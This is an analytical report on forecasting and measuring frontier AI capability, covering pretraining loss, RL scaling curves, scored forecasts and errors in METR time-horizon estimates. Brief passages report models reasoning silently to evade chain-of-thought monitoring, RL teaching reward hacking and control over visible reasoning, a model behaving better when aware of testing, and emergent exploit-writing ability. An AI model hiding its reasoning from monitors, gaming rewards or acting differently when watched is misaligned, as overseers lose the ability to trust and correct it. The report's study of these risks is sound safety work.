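Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Their calculation excludes the unreleased November model. The exact ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. But the ECI did not accelerate nearly as much over the same months.

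Two years earlier the reverse had happened, and capability sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, by about 40%. This pattern fits Epoch AI's view that the gains came from reasoning models.

The mismatch in 2026 can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither model had reasoning training. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points even without any improvement in post-training, but the actual gain was 27.

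One explanation is that the loss figures exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, because each prediction covers more text. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a larger improvement than the chart shows. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the loss fell faster before 2026 than it appears to, and the break is smaller. The break would remain, though, because the tokenizer changed in 2024.

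Ord's other objection is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models have trained on more code, so a model could improve a lot on this test and much less on everything else. Ivanov's results weaken this objection somewhat. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text rose and fell together across the 19 models, and the main estimate hardly changed depending on which loss was used. But this shows only that code is a reasonable test for those models, and OpenAI may have changed its mixture of training data more sharply than their developers did.

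The break in loss could also be real even though the index shows no matching break. Improvements in post-training may have slowed just as pretraining sped up, leaving the overall pace of improvement about the same. Or OpenAI may not yet have worked out how to use its better pretrained models. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two lead to different forecasts. If post-training has slowed permanently, a conversion based on 2026 models will work for a while. If it is only lagging, the same conversion will produce an overshoot when post-training catches up.

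In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have sped up progress at OpenAI and, about a year later, at Anthropic. OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly steady before and after the change. Some people instead attribute Anthropic's recent gains to a feedback loop in which AI coding agents speed up AI research. But nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because they weren't good enough in 2024, and a shared cause is a simpler explanation.

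The data are sparse, and the two explanations don't exclude each other. But if nostalgebraist is right, when a company's models start improving faster depends on when it adopts a training method. A developer's own past models are then a good guide only until the method changes, and the developer can't use the loss to predict that shift.

### Which abilities come with a lower loss

A developer who could accurately forecast the index score still wouldn't know which abilities the model would have. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones, even though he has the best view of OpenAI's data. Yudkowsky similarly remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

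OpenAI's November model, with a loss of 0.732, is already close to that range. At the rate seen between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lowering the loss to 0.70 would add 6 points to the index score, and lowering it to 0.68 would add 10. At the rate seen between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the gains would be 11 and 18 points. So a developer who could hit either loss exactly would still be uncertain of the index score, and would know even less about whether the model could, for example, design experiments or hide its intentions.

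Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower loss are better at reasoning without writing anything down. This affects the top of a capability window because many ways to supervise a model rely on reading its chain of thought, and a model that can solve a problem silently can also plan silently. They also found that reinforcement learning, along with training on text that other models wrote, can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which makes the text a less reliable sign of what the model is doing.

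A developer can therefore reach the same index score with a better pretrained model or with more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks the second route may be more dangerous. Anthropic post-trained four models of different sizes in the same generation and scored each for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Stronger pretrained models seem to generalise better from training in good behaviour. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can teach a model to chase points at the expense of what its developers wanted if even one environment (a task with automatic scoring) has a faulty reward, and Anthropic runs thousands of these environments.

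Kaplan accepts that this evidence is early. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan grants that stronger pretraining makes silent reasoning harder to monitor, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. The disagreement leaves developers without a fixed capability limit to stay below, because a score that is safe for a model built one way might not be safe for a model built the other way.

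### Whether reinforcement learning can be forecast

The gains from post-training would be less of a problem if developers could predict them from small runs, as they do with pretraining loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) made the first large attempt to test whether they can, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour), mostly training models on maths problems and testing them on held-out problems from the same collection.

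Pretraining loss follows a power law, but a pass rate can't rise above 100% and usually levels off well before that. Khatri and colleagues therefore used an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after C hours of reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. M is the amount of compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 45% after 2,000 hours, 57% after 18,000, and about 59% after 100,000.

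In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours of a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model also held when extended to 45,000. So if the reinforcement learning recipe is stable, a developer partway through a run can have a good idea of how well the model will perform at the end.

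These extrapolations are much shorter than those for pretraining. Marin's forecast covered a 300-fold increase in compute, while Khatri and colleagues extrapolated two or three times beyond their data. They also used the early part of the same run, so the developer has to start the expensive run before getting the forecast. That may be acceptable if the plan allows the developer to stop early, but such a forecast can't help the developer choose a pretrained model months beforehand.

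The ceiling is hard to estimate from early results for the same reason that the loss floor is. A second curve with a ceiling of 70%, M at 4,000 and B at 0.79 stays within about half a percentage point of the example curve between 500 and 4,000 GPU-hours. At 100,000 hours, the example curve is at 59% and the second is at 67%. Noise in the scores would easily hide the early difference. When Khatri and colleagues repeated their recommended recipe three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 points in either direction.

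Changes to the training recipe matter more. Khatri and colleagues found that many choices, such as the order of the training problems, mainly affect how fast a model approaches its ceiling, but others move the ceiling itself. For example, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. On tests with slopes like those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a 9-point difference in the middle of the range corresponds to about 2 to 5 index points, so this one change could move a model up to about halfway across a 10-point capability window.

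The test problems also resembled the training problems. A company that trains on thousands of environments wants to know how the model will perform on tasks it didn't reward, and accurate curves for the rewarded tasks don't show this. Performance on alignment research is particularly hard to forecast because much of that work has no automatic score. A developer would have to hope that skill at maths and programming carries over to it, then forecast by how much.

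Researchers have since begun to measure other effects of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for calculating how much each pressure in training makes a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups. They are concerned with misaligned traits, so the method could eventually help a developer predict how safe a model will be at a given capability level, but it doesn't predict the level itself.

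How far a company could improve an existing pretrained model is an open question, and possibly the most important one here for safety plans. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. This is a judgement without a fitted curve behind it, but no published curve rules it out. Such a system would be above the capability window in any plan that calls for AI only slightly better than human experts.

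## Predictions by developers and outside forecasters compared with results

The public mostly learns what an AI company expects of a particular model from goals, leaks or remarks made afterwards. Outside forecasters publish more numbers, but they usually predict when AI will reach some level, or the best score any model will have by a certain date. Either kind of statement can count as evidence if someone wrote down a quantity and a date before knowing the result. A forecast is too low if AI turns out more capable than the forecaster expected, and this is the kind of error that leads a developer to overshoot a capability window.

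### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." The Information nonetheless described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. A goal is hard to compare with a prediction, because a company may set a goal that it has only an even chance of meeting.

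OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal, a research intern, on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal set in 2025 seems to have been harder in one respect, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the intern would handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

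OpenAI's figures fit the easier 2026 definition better than the 2025 one. Its agents got better at researchers' tasks between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had judged its success by its own metrics. It seems fair to count the prediction as correct under the 2026 definition and unresolved under the 2025 one.

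Even clearly meeting the goal would not show that OpenAI can aim a model at a target capability level. The goal set a minimum level of ability but no maximum, so a system far better than an intern would also have met it, as would one that reached intern level in June. Under a safety plan that set both a minimum and a maximum, the system far better than an intern would have been a failure.

The wording of the second goal has changed more than once. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a 2026 post in which Altman and Pachocki expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, in tandem with its own researchers. The Decoder couldn't tell whether the reasons for the change were technical or social. By September, OpenAI was again reporting strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher"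 by the original date, but one that works under human supervision. Three days later, Lehane (2026) repeated that condition in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. If AI does 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028, the company will have met the "significant fraction" goal but not the original one.

Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's systems would start to make "small new discoveries" by 2026. That prediction was too modest, as Pachocki has since credited the company's models with groundbreaking mathematics.

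### Two models that disappointed

Most reports of models falling short of their developers' hopes have come from the press. In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that Orion, which OpenAI meant to be a big step beyond GPT-4, had not reached the performance the company wanted. For example, it did badly on coding questions unlike those it had trained on. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

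In a video that OpenAI published in April 2025, the people who built GPT-4.5 said they had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and thought they had succeeded, judging by effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). They may have landed close to their target for pretraining and still disappointed people who expected a leap in coding or reasoning. GPT-4.5 was stronger overall than GPT-4o but weaker than the reasoning model o3, despite having a better pretraining loss than o3.

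Orion may also have been part of a longer problem. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short comments, says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the spring of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw isn't certain of this account but thinks it is the best explanation so far for the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. If this account is right, several undershoots can lead to an overshoot, because the first model that works combines the improvements that the company failed to use in earlier ones.

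Meta had similar trouble with Llama 4 Behemoth, a model of about two trillion parameters. The company previewed it in April 2025, while it was still in training, and said it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and maths tests. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some employees doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions to be worth releasing.

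Outsiders can't measure the forecast error in either case, because the press reports describe people's disappointment but don't give the score that would have satisfied them. A company's staff may also have been disappointed despite predicting the loss correctly, because they overestimated how useful a model with that loss would be.

### Abilities that the developer did not aim for

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit security holes, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one test, models tried to turn known bugs in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a bug to run an attacker's code). Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic did not release the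 model generally, but gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first.

Anthropic was trying to improve the model's programming. It didn't plan the improvement in hacking, but its staff may well have expected it. Without a forecast from before training, we can't tell how large the surprise was. The case does show that a developer can aim at one ability and get a large change in another. Anthropic also noted that the same improvements help the model both exploit and patch bugs, which makes it harder to widen a capability window by holding back only the dangerous skill.

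OpenAI had a similar experience that summer with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, it imposed new security restrictions on 7 August because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, as its safety framework defines them. Work on Astra had to move to more secure research environments, and the computing power used for training experiments on models of its class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI shifted most of the freed computing power to other models. If the company had been confident beforehand that Astra would reach this level, it could have moved the work to secure environments earlier and avoided the interruption.

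It isn't clear how far Mythos Preview was from what Anthropic's earlier models suggested. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the question before Epoch AI had given the model an official score. dprkay (2026) later redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's index scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and thought the data fitted a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and a steeper trend. A jump makes the forecast wrong for one model, and the developer can measure the error and adjust, but a steeper trend makes forecasts from older models worse every month until the developer notices.

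### Forecasts that safety policies ask for

Companies also make forecasts under their safety policies, because they have to prepare safeguards before a model needs them. In February 2025, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the report on its abilities and risks) that there was a substantial probability its next model would need stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. In May, it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

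This was a rare correct forecast about a particular unfinished model, but it was very loose, since "substantial probability" could mean 20% or 80%. Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed them, so the outcome depended on Anthropic's caution as well as the model's capability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the work. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.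 Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

A statement like that is nearly impossible to score because it has no date or probability, and models may already have reached the level it describes when the forecast was made. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are a better example for system cards to follow. OpenAI named the quantities, recorded its forecasts during training, and later published the comparison with the results. If a system card also gave a range for each score, readers could check whether the company had been too confident.

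### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised one of the first serious AI forecasting contests. In August 2021, experienced forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems on which the record was then 6.9%, they predicted 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the exam covering 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. The other two benchmarks were in computer vision, and the forecasts were 2 points too low on one and 4 points too high on the other.

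The large error on MATH came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which was released in the last days before the deadline. If Google had waited another week, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Minerva was trained on a large collection of mathematical and scientific text, and Google's staff presumably had some idea beforehand that it would do well. The forecasters couldn't know that such a model was coming and could only extrapolate from the trend.

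In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) later used fitted curves instead of human judgement to predict how well AI agents would do in January 2026, eleven months ahead. They first fitted a straight line between the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a score on each benchmark. When they tested the method on older models, the typical error for a leading model was 9.5 percentage points, though some of those tests looked only two months ahead.

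The forecasters predicted that agents with a simple scaffold would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and that agents with the best scaffolds would reach 87%. The gap was wide because scaffolds had made a large difference before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the forecasters' own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

The best known model in January 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5. *The November Revolution* (2026), a self-published history, gives its score as 79.2%, while Anthropic reported 80.9%. The higher forecast was 6 to 8 points too high, about the error the earlier trials would suggest. With mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored about 74%, so the lower forecast was some 20 points too low. The gap between a simple scaffold and the best one was about 6 points instead of the predicted 33, probably because developers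 had trained models to do much of what scaffolds used to do. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that almost all their data predated reasoning models and that progress might be faster than they predicted.

They also predicted that an agent would first reach 90% around March 2026. The date was almost exactly right, since Anthropic announced 93.9% for Mythos Preview in April. But scores did not rise smoothly. Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 81%, and Mythos Preview, the next big model, scored 13 points higher. A forecaster who predicted the long-term trend perfectly would have overestimated Opus 4.6 by several points and underestimated Mythos Preview by a few.

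Their remaining forecasts are harder to score. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they predicted 66% with good elicitation. Anthropic had already reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn of 2025, but the model had ten attempts at each challenge. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they expected AI to match experts around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. That range reflects how few data points they had, but it is too wide for a developer to plan around.

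### Forecasts of time horizons

METR's first paper on time horizons contained the best-known trend in the field. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) reported that leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about 50 minutes half the time, and that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, the horizon after *t* months would be

H = 50 minutes × 2^(t/7)

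which gives about 6 hours for November 2026, 20 months later. Kinniment and colleagues then reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The extrapolation was too low by a factor of four and a half, or about 11 index points by Epoch AI's rough conversion.

The 2025 paper was less wrong than its headline figure of one doubling every seven months, because it also warned that progress might have accelerated in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) says METR put the faster rate at one doubling every three to five months. Those rates give 13 to 85 hours for November 2026, and the result falls well inside that range. But the faster trend rested on only six data points, and most people quoting the paper used the seven-month figure.

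*METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so cheaply. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the argument about budgets may still prove right in 2027.

Comparing horizons measured at different times is a little risky because METR has changed its tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The 27-hour figure comes from even newer tasks. The doubling time is fairly robust, though. It changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), while the individual horizons changed much more.

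*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast of the longest time horizon that would be measured for an AI model by the end of 2026, and its later revision. In January, the longest measured so far was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a bit less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra predicted 24 because recent progress looked faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra decided that the forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead.

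METR's November figure of 27 hours almost exactly matched the forecast that Cotra had abandoned. At the current rate, the horizon would be about 35 hours at the end of December, still within the original range and about a third of the revised guess. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon by the end of the year, and results on the new tasks may understate what models could do on the old kind of task. The revised forecast may therefore be less wrong than it looks. Still, a developer could easily make the same mistake of reacting strongly to one noisy result when a new model scores well above its target.

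Some forecasts have been far too high when applied to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with the length of tasks that AI agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. On the same comparison, the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast from April 2025, was more than 100 times too high. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than these forecasts implied.

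METR's tasks are tidier than most research, so part of this gap comes from measuring different things. But a safety plan needs a system that can do messy research, so a developer could hit its benchmark target exactly and still have a model well below the window in practice.

### When AI will automate AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has published updates to its forecasts through 2026. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly, and that they had found better ways to estimate the date and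 felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The big revision came less than three months later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

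Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their August model, the chance of a factor that high by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group.

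The August model was probably too low, but it may have been roughly right, because the result is itself an estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the overall speedup as about 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, an overall doubling implies a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, from AI. The bottom of the range implies only about 1.2, which would not have surprised anyone at the AI Futures Project.

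The dates can't be scored yet because neither milestone has arrived, but they show how unstable a forecast can be even when careful people update it every few months. The November post estimates that AI's acceleration of research is about five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, a scenario whose forecasters had by then moved to later dates.

### Trends that break at one company at a time

All the trend forecasts assume that progress will continue at a steady rate, but recent breaks in the trend have been large. A forecaster who extended the old trend line for a year past the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index would have predicted a score about 8 points too low.

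nostalgebraist points out that the chart of the best scores hides what happened at each company. The break in 2024 was really an OpenAI break. Its models pulled ahead of everyone else's, so for a while the industry's trend and OpenAI's trend were nearly the same. Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's to begin with, so after their own break in late 2025 they caught up and took over the lead. Because the two doublings in speed happened at different companies, the industry as a whole did not end up four times as fast as the original trend.

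An industry trend can therefore mislead a developer in either direction. If Anthropic had forecast its next model from the leading scores in early 2025, the forecast would have risen too steeply, because the faster growth was at OpenAI. A forecast from its own past models in late 2025 would have been too low. dprkay gives the recent trend on Anthropic's internal index as about 29 points a year. If that is double the earlier rate, a forecast based on the earlier rate would be 14 or 15 points too low after a year, which is more than the full width of a 10-point window.

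A break like this is also hard to spot at first. After three months, Anthropic's models would have been less than 4 points above the old trend line, a gap that could easily come from one unusually good model. The developer could confirm the new trend only after it had trained several models.

People also disagree about what caused the second break, and their explanations lead to different forecasts. Mowshowitz takes METR's report as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and he sees no clear bottleneck ahead. If he is right, the trend should keep getting steeper. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, the new trend should be roughly straight until the next change in method. Todd, writing earlier in the year, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate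 progress much. A straight line and a steepening curve would give a developer similar forecasts for its next model but very different ones for the model after that.

### The forecasts together

The table scores the forecasts that are specific enough to compare with results. Some are about a planned model, which is the kind of forecast a safety plan needs. The others are about the best model anyone has built or when one will arrive.

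| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A planned model** | | | | |
| OpenAI: GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems | During training, 2022 | A rate for each of six groups | Close for most groups | Small; too high on the easiest group |
| Marin: loss of the largest Delphi model | Before training | A specific loss | Within 0.2% | Very small |
| Marin: loss of its mixture-of-experts model | Before training | 2.252 | Lower | Too low about capability |
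| Anthropic: next model will need stricter safeguards | February 2025 | "Substantial probability" | Claude Opus 4 got them | Correct, but no number |
| **The best model by a date** | | | | |
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH, June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold, January 2026 | February 2025 | 87% | 79–81% | 6–8 points too high |
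| Pimpale and colleagues: the same, simple scaffold | February 2025 | 54% | About 74% | 20 points too low |
| METR's seven-month trend: time horizon, November 2026 | March 2025 | 6 hours | Up to 27 hours | 4.5 times too low |
| Cotra: time horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November | Close so far |
| Cotra: the same, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours | 27 hours in November | 3 to 4 times too high so far |
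| **When a level arrives** | | | | |
| OpenAI: research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI's measurements | On time, perhaps by an easier definition |
| Pimpale and colleagues: 90% on SWE-bench Verified | February 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 | A month too early |
| AI Futures Project: AI speeds up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026 | August 2026 | Under 4% chance | Estimated at 1.7 | Probably too low |

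Six of these forecasts underestimated AI's capabilities and three overestimated them, and the largest errors in test scores were underestimates. The six are not independent evidence, because the arrival of reasoning models explains much of the error in both the SWE-bench forecast for simple scaffolds and METR's trend. Cotra's revised guess and Naam's comparisons suggest that people who have learned to expect fast progress can overcorrect. A developer that added a few points to every forecast would have done better on average over these years, but worse in the case of GPT-4.5.

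Selective publication further distorts the record. Companies tend to announce forecasts that came true, while failures such as Orion mostly become public when an employee talks to a reporter. Forecasters are also more likely to write about a prediction when the result surprised them. Anthropic let METR freely share the overall conclusions of its report on the company but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't judge for themselves.

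Selective publishing could make a company's targeting look much more precise than it is. Suppose a company's targeting errors have a standard deviation of 5 index points, but it publishes only the forecasts that came within 2 points. It would publish about 31% of them, and their errors would have a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Anyone who trusted the published record would think the company was almost certain to hit a 10-point window, when the true chance would be 68%.

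The number of relevant cases is very small. Four forecasts in the table are each about a single planned model. Two of them predict loss, and one is a verbal statement about safeguards. The fourth, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, is the only one that gives numbers for a particular model's abilities, and it covers short programming problems for a model from before reasoning training. It can't be used to estimate a standard deviation for the models that safety plans are about.

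Companies have good reason to keep better evidence private, since competitors could learn what is coming from a forecast for an unreleased model. But an outside evaluator could keep the forecast confidential until the model is finished, then publish only the error in index points and whether the result fell inside the predicted range. That would reveal little about how the company trained the model. If companies committed to this process before each large training run, they also couldn't choose afterwards which misses to leave out.

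## How exactly a finished model's capability can be measured

An outside evaluator can publish a targeting error in index points only if someone can measure the finished model's capability to within a few points. If the tests can't distinguish a model at 150 from one at 157, a developer that aimed for 150 won't know whether it hit the target or overshot by 7 points, or how to correct its aim for the next model. Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, but even a well-elicited model's score contains measurement error.

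### Fitting a time horizon

These errors are easiest to see in METR's time horizons, because METR and outside analysts have reworked the same data in many ways. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the calculation. A model tries each task several times, and each attempt is a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of passing a task that takes a person time *t* is

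p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks belong to families, and each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so that twenty near-copies don't count as much as twenty unrelated tasks. To get an interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

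The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, so β was about 0.6. This makes the curve shallow, which implies that the model would still pass about 37% of tasks that take a person 30 hours.

When the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the curve's slope β had stayed the same, its horizon would have been about 24 hours. An error of 10 percentage points is easy to make, since only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. With 31 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the luck of which tasks METR included would typically move the measured rate by about 9 points.

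### The error in months of progress

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the interval covers 13 months of progress. Anthropic had released the previous model, Opus 4.5, only two and a half months earlier. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. (METR later corrected a fitting mistake, which brought the 14.5 hours down to 12.)

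By Epoch AI's rough conversion, 3.6 doublings are about 18 index points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If a developer measures a model at the middle of a 10-point capability window with an error of that size, and knows nothing else about it, there is a 28% chance that the model is really outside the window. If a forecast made before training also put the model in the middle, with an independent error whose standard deviation was 5 points, that chance would fall to 14%. The real interval extends further above the estimate than below it, so an overshoot is more likely than in this calculation.

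The interval leaves out several other sources of error. The table shows their estimated sizes, mostly for Opus 4.6, converted to months at the current doubling time and to index points.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Months of progress | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks (the 95% interval) | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 from end to end | 18 from end to end |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower | 2.2 | 3.1 |
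| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower; 0 to 60% is possible | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| A shared error in human times, as large as the usual difference between people | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3 to 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The fourth row needs explanation. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest are therefore probably shorter than listed, which makes the best models look better than they are. ErnestScribbler, who calculated the last two rows, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task can look shorter than it is if most people who tried it failed. These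 errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

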